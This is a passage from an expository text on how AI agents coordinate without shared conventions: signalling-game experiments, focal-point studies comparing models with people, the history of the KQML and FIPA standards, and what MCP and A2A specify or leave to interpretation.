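which exceeds 5 only if p is greater than 0.75. With no shared code, p is 0.5 and the signal is worth nothing. Even a clear majority habit may not be enough. If 70% of agents take the light to mean a cat, just as 70% read dates day first in the earlier example, an Alice who follows the majority can expect only 20 × 0.7 − 10 = 4.

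Bob should be less cautious than Alice. Once she has signalled, he should guess if his chance p of being right is above 52.5%, because guessing is then better than declining (20p − 10 > 0.5). Alice therefore can't count on Bob to decline when her signal is ambiguous.

A published rule that the light means a cat would let every pair of agents earn 10. Removing the wall earns only 5, but it works even between agents whose developers did not anticipate lights or animals.

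### Opposite "natural" readings

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the description and chooses each action when its turn comes. A code agent writes a program for both roles in advance, and the researchers paired Alice's half of one program with Bob's half of another. They explained cross-play in the instructions and asked the agents to make choices that would do well in it.

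In one game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then reasoned that turning the light on usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, and called "light on = dog" the natural convention. Neither choice was foolish, but the pair lost because their codes didn't match.

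Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently, so it coordinated well with itself. Other models had no stable code. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same position 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. Wording also affected the models' choices, even though the payoffs stayed the same. The GPT models removed the wall more often when the choice was between a red and a blue light, and Qwen3-14B ended the game more often when the description was in German.

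A model with a settled idea of what is natural should be able to use it with a copy of itself. The researchers therefore told the text agents that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. This made the models more willing to rely on a convention but did not give them one. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%. Otherwise it turned on the light for both animals, so the two copies shared no usable code. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall more than 95% of the time. Once told about their partner, they did so around 50% of the time when they saw a dog.

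Other games suit identical partners better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partner ran the same model and had them play single-round games without messages. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of seven types of two-player game. But several smaller models scored below −0.5 where the players had to choose different actions, as when a call drops and only one person should ring back. Every model was told about its partner, so the study cannot show how much that information helped or hurt. In some of these games, payoffs can also make one action stand out, whereas the two codes in Cat and Dog are exact mirror images.

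Code agents had similar trouble. Many used an ordering, but they disagreed about which one. In Cat and Dog, some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so the light meant a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so darkness meant a cat. A related game, in which Alice signals the colour of a lever with a square or a circle, produced three incompatible codes. Grok 4.1 Fast matched colours to shapes in the order the instructions listed them, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted both lists alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 revealed the correct lever in the first round and then used a square to mean "same as last time".

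### The coordination-friendly definition

Hayler and colleagues call their shared text a coordination-friendly definition. The version they wrote by hand tells an agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, and gives two questions for recognising one:

- Could a different, equivalent signalling convention replace this one?
- If the players are in symmetric positions, could their roles be swapped?

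In Cat and Dog, an agent that asks the first question finds that the light could just as well mean the other animal, so it rejects the signal and removes the wall. The definition doesn't include walls or lights, so developers could agree on it before they knew what game their agents would face.

Agents must still interpret the text. According to a note in it, most actions rely on some convention, and the agent has to judge whether that convention is "arbitrary or essential". Two agents could judge this differently, which is the regress objection on a small scale.

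The researchers also used a program to search for a better definition. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to candidate texts, such as adding, removing or rewording a point. For each candidate, code agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and one other game, and a second model revised any program that broke the candidate definition. The search scored the revised programs in cross-play and kept the candidates that no other candidate beat across both games. The winning text is about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one. Under it, agents should choose actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations and "avoid actions that are good only if a partner infers one specific unstated rationale".

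The machine-found text is worded more like the calculation above. It lets an agent consider how many partners would understand a signal, so the agent doesn't have to reject the signal merely because another code was possible. When Grok 4.1 Fast played copies of itself as a text agent, it did better with this text than with the handwritten one, although the search had used only code agents. Mixed pairs of code agents gained modestly, but programs that the same model had written independently did not generally gain.

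### Results in mixed pairs

Text agents from different makers consistently removed the wall in Cat and Dog when given the handwritten definition. The researchers repeated the test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, running five games for each combination of models as Alice and Bob. The 12 combinations of different models averaged a score of 2.9 without the definition, but every combination scored exactly 5 with it, including each model paired with itself.

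In another version of the test, the prompt gave examples of good play from three other games instead of a principle. The mixed pairs then averaged 4.8, close to the safe score, but their results varied much more. Some pairs averaged 7, while Grok 4.5 as Alice and Gemini 3.1 Pro as Bob averaged −1. Five games per combination are too few to rank the pairs, but the results suggest that the principle mainly made play more reliable, since the average score with examples was close to the average with the principle.

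The mixed results for text agents cover little beyond Cat and Dog. In Hint-Guess, where an agent shows one of its own cards to hint at one of its partner's, mixed pairs did well without any definition. They chose cards based on resemblances between them, much as people do.

Mixed pairs did badly in a small version of the card game Hanabi, in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that pointed to both a useful card and a useless one. GPT-5.2 assumed a convention common among human players, that hints point only to cards worth playing, so it played the useless card and lost the game. Neither definition raised text agents' scores in this version.

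### Results in same-model pairs

The broadest test of text agents covers nine games, but it pairs Grok 4.1 Fast only with Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 only with GPT-5.2. Besides Cat and Dog, the games are:

- Ad Hoc Conventions: ten rounds of the lever game, with the same payoffs as Cat and Dog. A harder version scrambles the link between the button Alice presses and the shape Bob sees.
- Tiny Hanabi: each player holds a hidden card, and the first player's move can reveal it. Signalling can earn 10, and a safe pair of moves earns 8. Only one code earns the full 10 in the original version, while a symmetric version has two equally good codes.
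- Matrix Game: one player picks a row and the other a column of an 11 × 11 table.
- Brittle Bridge: both players must cross a bridge that collapses, at a cost of 1,000, if they are on it together for more than one turn.
- Narrow Tunnel: the players must pass each other where there is room for only one. The researchers took the idea from a video of two Waymo cars that each kept giving way to the other.
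- Permuted Levers: the players try to pick the same lever, but each sees a different numbering.

The next table shows results with and without the handwritten definition. A game counts as a failure if its score falls to that game's threshold, which is zero in Cat and Dog.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, failures | Grok 4.1 Fast, score | GPT-5.2, failures | GPT-5.2, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
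| Ad Hoc Conventions | 4% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions, scrambled | 8% → 4% | 82.0 → 49.6 | 14% → 2% | 77.0 → 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 21% → 3% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 20% → 13% | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.7 → −15.9 | 10% → 10% | −13.0 → −13.7 |
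| Narrow Tunnel | 0% → 0% | −5.6 → −5.9 | 2% → 2% | −8.9 → −8.4 |
| Permuted Levers | 2% → 2% | 6.1 → 6.3 | 2% → 2% | 7.2 → 6.9 |

Failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. These counts somewhat overstate how well the definition worked, because several of the falls are small enough to be chance, with each figure based on 50 or 100 plays. In both versions of Ad Hoc Conventions, failures became rarer but the average score dropped sharply. Only in Cat and Dog did both models fail clearly less often and also score higher.

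In Brittle Bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast failed more often with the definition but scored far better. Without it, the bridge collapsed in some games, which accounts for nearly all of the −149.7 score. With it, the bridge apparently never collapsed, but both agents sometimes waited for the other to go first. One of them had to lead, but under the definition, agents should avoid arbitrary roles such as leader.

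### Agents that write code

For code agents, the researchers ran mixed pairs on every game in the table, using programs written by five models from five developers. The definition raised their average payoff in Cat and Dog from −0.5 to 4.5. It also helped in a game where one lever has a payoff of 1.01 and another has a lower payoff but is marked with a big red arrow. Without the definition, Claude Opus 4.5 always chose the marked lever and Gemini 3 Pro always chose the 1.01 lever. With it, the agents consistently chose the 1.01 lever, although the definition has no rule for such a conflict.

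Elsewhere the definition did little to close the gap between self-play and cross-play. Hayler and colleagues found that code agents changed their programs in response to it, but rarely allowed for unusual cases. A text agent can reconsider when its partner does something unexpected, whereas a program has to include a response in advance.

### The cost of playing safe

Ad Hoc Conventions shows what the agents gave up. Suppose Alice signals in every round and keeps the same code, while Bob guesses at random in the first round and then adapts. If his first guess is wrong, it scores −10, and nine correct guesses bring the total to 80. If it is correct, the total is 100. The average is 90, compared with 50 for revealing the lever in all ten rounds. Over n rounds, learning a code averages 10(n − 1) and revealing the lever gives 5n, so learning a code has the higher average when there are at least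 three rounds.

Text agents often managed this by themselves. GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 without the definition but exactly 50 with it, because it then revealed the lever every time. A code that would be reckless in a single meeting is worth establishing when the same partners will meet again, and the handwritten text does not distinguish these cases. The text could perhaps add that, in repeated meetings, the sender keeps its code and the receiver adapts, but the researchers did not test this addition.

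A written principle can also make agents lose a convention they already share. In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, mixed pairs of code agents averaged 9.53 out of 10 without the definition. Their programs mostly linked move A to card 1 and move C to card 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. This convention is arbitrary under the definition, because the reverse would work equally well. With the definition, the average fell to 7.10, below the 8 available from the safe moves. The definition weakened a convention that had worked, and not all the programs replaced it with the same safe choice.

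Hayler and colleagues accept this kind of loss because they consider missed opportunities better than catastrophic mismatches. That seems right when a bridge may collapse, but less so when agents work together every day and the safe option can cut what they earn by almost half.

### Newer models

More capable models don't reliably play Cat and Dog more safely. The next table shows how often three models from 2026, playing Alice without the definition, removed the wall at three levels of reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it answers).

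| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal but hurt GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. The researchers found that smaller models with more room to reason were more likely to imagine a shared convention. With the definition, GPT-5 mini scored 4.92 at high effort.

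These rates show how often a model takes the risk of signaling, which matters most when the partner is a stranger. They are not failure rates, because a model that always signals can still earn 10 if its partner reads the code correctly, as Gemini 3 Pro did with its own copies. Of the three models in the table, only Grok 4.5 also appears in the tests with the definition.

### Focal points in models and people

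Cat and Dog has no focal point that would single out one code, but many real choices have one. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on questions of this kind. The human answers came from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions in each city. Participants either picked an option for themselves, guessed what a partner had picked, or tried to choose the same option as the partner.

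The coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer. If mⱼ of n participants choose option j, the index is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1). Suppose ten people have five options, and six choose Saturday night while four choose Sunday night. The index is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9) = 0.47. The researchers multiply the index by the number of options, which gives 2.33 here. On this scale, random choice gives about 1, and full agreement among five options gives 5.

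The table shows the scaled index for people and for two families of models, each measured within the family. The last three rows show results for prompts with an added instruction.

| Task | Amsterdam: people | Llama | Qwen | Nottingham: people | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
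| Coordinate, "saliency" | – | 2.39 | 2.17 | – | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| Coordinate, "all-features" | – | 2.17 | 2.08 | – | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| Coordinate, "culture" | – | 2.59 | 2.80 | – | 2.66 | 2.31 |

People gave varied answers when picking for themselves and converged when they had to match someone. The models' scores rose by 0.15 to 0.29, compared with rises of 0.73 and 0.98 for people. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from limited variety in their answers, and only a little from thinking about the partner. Aharon and colleagues give the same explanation for why models from one family agree more than a mixed group does. When they pooled seven models from three families, people clearly did better than the pool on the Nottingham questions that involved a partner.

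The largest gaps were on three Nottingham questions. Asked to choose a time of the week, people mostly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. From a list of four US states and Ontario, people chose Florida, while the models tended to take the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. People chose to win money over chocolate, champagne, a trophy or nothing, and reached an index of 4.33. The models often chose chocolate and reached 2.71. More reasoning didn't help here either. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option.

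Two of the added instructions resemble a coordination-friendly definition because they state a general principle. "Saliency" recommends an option entirely different from the others. "All-features" ranks four properties, such as being the only option of its kind or the most extreme. Neither helped the mixed group of models much, probably because such principles often leave several answers. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, for example, only 2000 starts a new millennium, but only 1979 is prime, and models often chose it for that reason. Crawford's condition for coordinating by thought alone was that the agents share a principle that singles out one option. In Cat and Dog, removing the wall meets this condition because no other action is both safe and nearly as good.

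The "culture" instruction tells the model that it comes from Nottingham or Amsterdam and that its partner is a person from the same city, then asks for what the two of them would like. This gives all the models the same population to base their choices on, and nearly all of them chose Saturday night on the question about times of the week. The mixed group matched or surpassed people in both cities. The comparison with the other instructions isn't entirely clean, because those described the partner as another language model. The culture instruction also didn't help with Florida, and GPT-oss-120B sometimes relied too heavily on the city, choosing 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year.

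Models that agree with each other may also disagree with people. When Aharon and colleagues combined human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B on the Nottingham coordination task, the index was 0.87 lower than for people alone. The "culture" instruction reduced the loss to 0.49, while "saliency" increased it to 1.04. On the question about Florida, "saliency" raised the models' agreement with each other to the human level, but the answer they agreed on was Ontario.

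## KQML and FIPA: the first agent communication standards

In the 1990s, researchers tried to design a standard language in which any agent could talk to any other. Those agents were ordinary programs, with no trained habits to rely on where the standard was incomplete, so the designers tried to define what each message meant as well as its form.

Work on agent communication standards began with the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which the US defence research agency ARPA launched around 1990. According to Botti's *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), the project's members concluded that agents need a formal notation for facts, a way to define the terms in those facts, and a language for exchanging the facts. The language for exchange was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML).

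A group of companies and universities founded the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) in Switzerland in 1996 to write a fuller set of standards. Despite the name, its agents were software. FIPA had 56 members from 17 countries by January 2000, and its members over the years included IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Sun and Fujitsu. Its language, FIPA-ACL, drew heavily on Arcol, which France Télécom had proposed in its *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*. Arcol came from a system that helped human users through conversation, which may explain why FIPA's definitions assume honest and cooperative speakers.

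### One message, field by field

FIPA's *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) defines 22 types of message and gives examples of each. In one, a buyer asks a seller for an offer on plums.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type of message | cfp (call for proposals) | What the sender is doing by sending the message |
| Sender | j | The buyer |
| Receiver | i | The seller |
| Content | Sell 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10 (written as a logical formula) | The action wanted and its conditions |
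| Language | fipa-sl | The notation used in the content |
| Ontology | fruit-market | The vocabulary that defines terms such as "plum" and "price" |

Further fields can name the protocol in use or link a reply to an earlier message.

The type of message is called a performative, because sending the message performs an act such as asking, offering or refusing. The idea comes from speech act theory, which treats speaking as a kind of action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) gives the example of a football match, where saying "foul" makes something a foul only if the referee says it, not a player.

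An ontology defines the things agents talk about and how those things are related. Agents need one because ordinary words are ambiguous. A "quote", for instance, can be the last price on a stock exchange or an offer to sell.

FIPA's plum example shows how much depends on the ontology. The seller offers a price of 5, which the accompanying explanation gives as $5, but the message contains only the number. It also doesn't specify whether 5 is the price of the whole order or of one box, which would bring the total to 250. The fruit-market ontology would have to settle both points, but the specification gives only its name. The delivery date 030405 was ambiguous in the same way, though FIPA's designers had at least provided a field to name the ontology that should resolve the ambiguity.

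### A sale under the contract net protocol

FIPA also published interaction protocols, which set out the order of messages in common kinds of exchange. The contract net protocol awards a task by inviting bids. For the plums, it works as follows:

1. The buyer sends a call for proposals to several sellers, with a deadline for replies.
2. Each seller sends either a proposal, such as a price of 5, or a refusal with a reason.
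3. The buyer compares the proposals. It accepts one and rejects the others, and can explain that a price was too high.
4. The chosen seller carries out the sale and informs the buyer that it is done. If the attempt fails, the seller sends a failure message with a reason.

The protocol sets who speaks first and who waits, so the agents avoid the dropped phone call problem. The deadline prevents a silent seller from holding up the sale. The agents still decide what to bid and which bid to accept.

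An agent that cannot interpret a message replies "not-understood", for example because it doesn't recognise the ontology. This is the only one of the 22 message types that every FIPA-compliant agent must support. Two compliant agents might therefore be able to tell each other only that they don't understand. The reply also doesn't help when neither agent notices a misunderstanding. A seller that mistakes 5 for the price per box, for example, wouldn't send it.

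### Dialects of KQML

KQML described its message types informally, so developers had to work out the details. Its basic type, "tell", reported something from the sender's store of knowledge. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Munindar Singh observed that agents from different vendors, and even from different research projects, could not understand each other because they used unfamiliar terms in the content and also interpreted the basic message types differently.

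Developers were also notorious for replacing most of the message types with variants of "tell". A request then became a statement that the sender wanted something, and the receiver had to work out from the content that it was a request. KQML's standard list of types was of little use to these agents.

### FIPA's meaning of "inform"

FIPA hoped to prevent such dialects by giving every message type a definition in formal logic. Suppose that agent i informs agent j of a statement φ. The definition has two parts:

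Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Here Bᵢφ means that i believes φ, Bifⱼφ means that j believes either that φ is true or that it is false, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being sure. The precondition is therefore that the sender believes φ and does not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe φ, but FIPA doesn't guarantee this, because the receiver may not trust the sender.

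The second half of the precondition distinguishes "inform" from two similar message types. The sender should use "confirm" if it thinks the receiver is unsure, and "disconfirm" to correct a mistaken belief. Singh pointed out that this rules out some ordinary remarks. For example, two agents that have just agreed on a price cannot close the deal by repeating it, since each believes the other already knows it.

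FIPA defines many other message types through "inform". When the buyer accepts the proposal, it formally informs the seller that it intends the seller to carry out the sale. The seller's proposal is a statement that the seller will intend to sell once the buyer wants it to. FIPA treats an intention as a goal that the agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. A seller that never delivers can therefore claim it came to believe delivery was impossible, and the buyer cannot refute this.

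### Why an observer cannot check it

Suppose one weather agent reports rain when its sensor is wet, and another reports rain every hour regardless. On a rainy day they send the same message, although only the first has anything resembling a belief about the weather. An observer who sees only that message cannot tell which agent meets FIPA's precondition.

Reading the code may not help either. Singh noted that few programs have a part labelled "beliefs", and that two programs with identical contents in such a part can still behave differently. If a program has no such part, anyone can claim anything about what it believes. FIPA deliberately left developers free to build agents as they liked, and its specification allows an intention to exist only in the "programming assumptions" of a simple program. This made the standard easier to implement but left inspectors with nothing definite to look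 for. FIPA acknowledged in the same document that it had not solved the problem of checking whether an agent does what the specification requires, known as conformance testing.

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge described the problem as determining whether a program respects a language's defined meanings whenever it communicates. Checking the form of the messages is trivial by comparison. In *Verifying That Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), he designed a language for which checking the meanings was a realistic possibility. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later checked agents written in a language based on beliefs, desires and intentions. They used model checking, an automatic method that tests whether a program with a finite number of states meets a logical specification.

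These methods help developers test their own agents. They are much less useful when a company's agent deals with a competitor's, because the competitor is unlikely to hand over its code.

### Meaning as public commitment

Singh proposed defining messages by what they commit the parties to, and other researchers developed the idea further. An auction bidder is committed to their bid whatever they were thinking when they raised their hand. Under this approach, an agent that sends an offer is committed to it in the same way. The table compares the two ways of interpreting the plum sale.

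| Message | FIPA's meaning | Meaning as a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The seller will intend to sell at 5 once the buyer wants it to | The seller must supply the plums at 5 if the buyer accepts |
| Acceptance | The buyer intends the seller to carry out the sale | The buyer must pay, and the seller must supply the plums |
| Failure | The seller tried, did not succeed and no longer intends to sell | The seller has broken its commitment, unless the rules release it |

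An observer with a record of the messages can tell what each agent is obliged to do without knowing how either agent works. According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), many modern approaches prefer to give messages this kind of public meaning.

Commitments also have limits. A record of messages shows that the seller owes plums, but not whether the plums arrived, so someone must also observe the delivery. A commitment without a deadline can never be clearly broken, because the seller may still deliver tomorrow. A record of broken commitments achieves little unless someone can impose a penalty.

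The parties can also disagree about which commitments exist. If the buyer accepts just before an offer expires and the message arrives just after, the buyer's record will show a sale that the seller's doesn't. Chopra and colleagues describe a related case in which a seller has shipped the goods but received no payment message. The seller cannot tell whether the buyer never sent it or the network delayed it. They suggest that the seller send up to five daily reminders.

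Commitments don't remove the need for an ontology either. Both parties may agree that the seller must supply 50 boxes at 5 and still disagree about the bill. Commitments also don't reveal whether a speaker is sincere. A community can hold an agent responsible for false statements, but it can't then tell an honest mistake from a lie. Singh accepted that a protocol requiring sincerity must include some test of what an agent believes.

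### What developers used

Developers could adopt FIPA's message format without its formal meanings. JADE, a widely used platform for building agents in Java, supported FIPA's messages and interaction protocols early on. But the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* notes that the platform did not explicitly take the meaning of the language into account. The add-on was written to do this, and could stop an agent from sending, for example, an "inform" message whose content was an action instead of a statement.

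JADE developers without the add-on still shared a message format and patterns of exchange. They had to agree on the rest among themselves, which is easy enough when one team writes all the agents.

Several other platforms adopted FIPA's standards, but FIPA never gained the commercial support its founders had hoped for. The Swiss organisation dissolved in 2005, and a standards committee of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, took its place. Its language outlasted the organisation. Chopra and colleagues call FIPA's approach "long outdated" but note that popular frameworks for programming multi-agent systems still use message types based on mental states.

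### Why the standards did not spread

Researchers in this tradition often blame the unverifiable definitions for these standards' failure to spread. That explanation fits a market where strangers' agents trade and a company needs to know who broke the rules. But it doesn't explain why web protocols spread even though most of their meanings were defined in ordinary prose. Commitments, a checkable alternative available from the late 1990s, didn't become a widely used standard either. In 2025, Chopra and colleagues still listed their two main tools for programming with commitments as alpha and beta versions.

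*A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) attributes FIPA's limited uptake, mainly in academic and defence projects, to complex ontology management and verbose XML encodings. The ontologies were probably a serious obstacle. If 20 companies each have their own vocabulary, they need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 translations to cover every pair. A common ontology reduces this to 20, but the companies must first agree on it, and somebody must keep it up to date. The encodings are a less convincing explanation, because KQML and FIPA's own examples use a fairly compact notation, and businesses did adopt web services, which relied heavily on verbose XML.

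Web services also competed with these standards. From about 2000, they let a program call functions on another company's computer through ordinary web connections. A programmer read the documentation, learned, for example, that prices were in dollars per box, and wrote code accordingly. This took work for each new connection, but it required no shared ontology and no theory of belief. Many companies didn't need agents that could negotiate with unfamiliar agents, so the simpler tool was enough.

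Weak demand may be the most basic explanation, though it is hard to separate from the others. Wooldridge called interoperability perhaps the biggest single obstacle to wider industrial use of agents, so weak demand may have been an effect as well as a cause. Companies had little reason to adopt a common language while few others used it, just as an agent in the date example gains nothing by switching before enough others have switched. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *Agent Communication Languages*, also pointed to a lack of services for agents to find, register and authenticate each other, and thought that solutions to these problems could "make or break" a language.

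The effort that shared vocabularies required and the lack of demand seem to explain more of the standards' limited adoption than the verification problem does. Companies that control both ends of a connection can settle meanings internally, and most of them did not want to deal with unknown agents. The verification problem would have mattered more if the open markets that FIPA prepared for had appeared.

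### How researchers judge today's protocols

Botti argues that much of what developers now call "agentic AI" repeats work on multi-agent systems from the 1990s. He warns that today's agent frameworks have the same kind of fragmentation that led researchers to write the earlier standards. He welcomes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools and data, as a step in the right direction. He also grants that agents built on language models can interpret instructions nobody anticipated, a flexibility the older systems lacked.

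The newer designs do reflect some practical lessons. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) contrasts the older, logic-based languages with today's lighter protocols, which fit into existing software and let agents discover what others can do. These features provide part of what Labrou and colleagues found missing.

The treatment of meaning has changed less. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that FIPA's ontology field "named the problem without solving it", and that MCP and A2A again standardise a message's envelope but not its meaning. In its example, a well-formed request to book a flight contains a phrase in ordinary language, and the receiving agent's model has to guess what the phrase means. *G2CP* (2026) observes that agents built on language models typically abandon structured messages for natural language, and proposes messages based on operations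 on a shared knowledge graph.

Chopra and colleagues criticise today's agent frameworks for a different reason. Many arrange agents in fixed workflows, which the researchers consider too rigid to handle exceptions. Their alternative specifies the information each message needs instead of the order of messages. In their example of a purchase, the buyer's request introduces an order number and an item. The buyer can pay at any time after sending the request, and the seller can ship at any time after receiving it, so payment and shipment can happen in either order.

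A program can check such a protocol before anyone builds an agent. In a faulty version of the purchase, both the payment and the shipment set the field "paid". The checker found that the two agents could set it at the same time, possibly to different values. It also found that no message supplied the field "status", so the exchange could never finish. FIPA's protocols lacked a formal model that would allow such checks.

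The researchers go further and claim that agents can work together only if meaning is specified explicitly. This seems too strong for joint problem-solving, since copies of gpt-5 did almost perfectly in the maze experiments without a specified coordinate scheme. The claim is more plausible for agreements that someone may later have to enforce. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) notes that neither MCP nor A2A natively covers trust, pricing or accountability. A language model may well guess correctly that the seller's 5 is a price in dollars per box. But if the buyer's agent reads it as the price of the whole order, the two companies disagree by $245, and the messages alone don't settle who is right.

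## MCP and A2A: what today's standards fix and what they leave open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers how an agent uses tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers how one agent hands work to another. FIPA defined the meaning of messages in formal logic. MCP and A2A do not, and they leave much of that meaning to descriptions in ordinary language, which the agents' models have to interpret.

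Suppose a delivery company's agent needs a toll-free driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport. It gives the job to another company's route planner, which uses an MCP tool to check the weather along the way. The planner is the sample agent in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, now at version 1.0. The weather tool is an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP version of 28 July 2026.

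### Reading the Agent Card

The delivery agent first fetches the planner's Agent Card, a machine-readable file with a fixed name and location on the planner's website. The card lists the planner's network addresses, the protocol version at each address, the accepted login methods and the planner's skills.

A client can test some of these entries. For example, if the card doesn't declare push notifications, the planner must return a specific error to any request to set them up. If the card wrongly declares them, a client will find out the first time it tries to use them.

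The card describes skills mostly in prose. It describes the planner's "Traffic-Aware Route Optimizer" as calculating the optimal route, but doesn't define whether "optimal" means fastest, shortest or cheapest. The skill accepts structured data in JSON format, but the card doesn't list the expected fields. The only guide is a sample request, which gives the start and end as latitude and longitude and includes the preference "avoid_ferries". A client that needs to avoid tolls might try "avoid_tolls", but nothing in the card confirms that the planner supports this term. A planner that silently ignored unknown preferences could return a route with tolls and report success.

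### Sending the job

The delivery agent can avoid guessing field names by writing in English. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), gives the example request "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". A2A specifies that the message carrying this text has an ID, a role (user or agent), and one or more parts containing text, a file or structured data.

FIPA had 22 message types to distinguish what a sender was doing. A2A has separate operations for checking and cancelling a task, but a client uses the same "send message" operation to start a task, answer a question, correct an instruction or refuse a request for permission. A task ID can link the message to an existing task, but the receiving agent otherwise has to work out from the text what the client is doing.

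A2A's own timestamps must start with a four-digit year and use Coordinated Universal Time, so an ambiguous date like 030405 cannot appear in them. The rule doesn't cover dates that an agent writes in the text of a message.

The planner's reply can also get lost after the planner has accepted the job, and the delivery agent may then send the request again. A2A lets agents recognise repeats by their message ID but doesn't require it, so the second request may start a second task. A duplicate task does little harm when the job is to plan a route, but an agent that books vans might book two.

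The specification contradicts itself about when the reply should come. One passage requires the operation to return immediately, but another makes it wait, by default, until the task has ended or the agent needs something from the client. Ghumare's guide follows the second passage and identifies this default as the most likely cause of timeouts in calls to an agent.

### Following the task

The planner reports its progress as one of nine defined states. Four are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Two mean that the planner is waiting for more input or authorization. The others are submitted, working and unspecified. Because the states are fixed, a program can tell when to stop waiting without understanding English.

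The explanations that accompany A2A's task states are free text. In one of the specification's examples, a travel agent switches a task to "input required" and asks where the user wants to fly from and to. When a task needs authorization, the agent must explain what it needs, but the specification doesn't prescribe a format. A client may therefore have to decide whether to permit a destructive action based on a paragraph that its model could misread.

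The agent doing the work also decides when a task is complete. If the planner returns a route with a toll bridge and marks the task as completed, its use of that state will pass any format check.

Clients can ask for the current state, keep a connection open or receive notifications at an address they have registered. A client that loses its connection may miss some of the messages attached to updates. Under the specification, developers should therefore not rely on messages for critical information, and agents should return results as separate objects called artifacts.

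### Calling the weather tool

A2A doesn't cover how the planner does the job. When the planner needs the weather, it acts as an MCP client and asks a server for its list of tools. One tool on the list takes a location and returns a temperature, a humidity percentage and a description of the conditions. Each tool has a schema that defines its fields and their types.

In the documentation's example, the tool returns a temperature of 22.5. The schema requires only a number, and the unit appears in the field's free-text description, "Temperature in celsius". If the planner's model ignores the description and reads the value as Fahrenheit, it will interpret 22.5 as about −5 °C and may reroute the van to avoid nonexistent ice. A server that mistakenly returned 72.5, the same temperature in Fahrenheit, would also pass the schema check. A field named "temperature_celsius" would be harder to misread,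 much as GPT-5's "r1c2" was in the maze.

Another weather tool in the same document returns plain text that includes "72°F". This is harder for ordinary software to process, but a language model is less likely to misread it because the unit is next to the number. A structured message can therefore be more ambiguous than a sentence if its designer leaves out the unit.

The tool's input has a similar gap. The schema accepts any text as a location, while the description specifies a city name or zip code. "Mountain View" satisfies both, but California and Arkansas each have a town of that name. The planner could avoid the ambiguity by sending a zip code.

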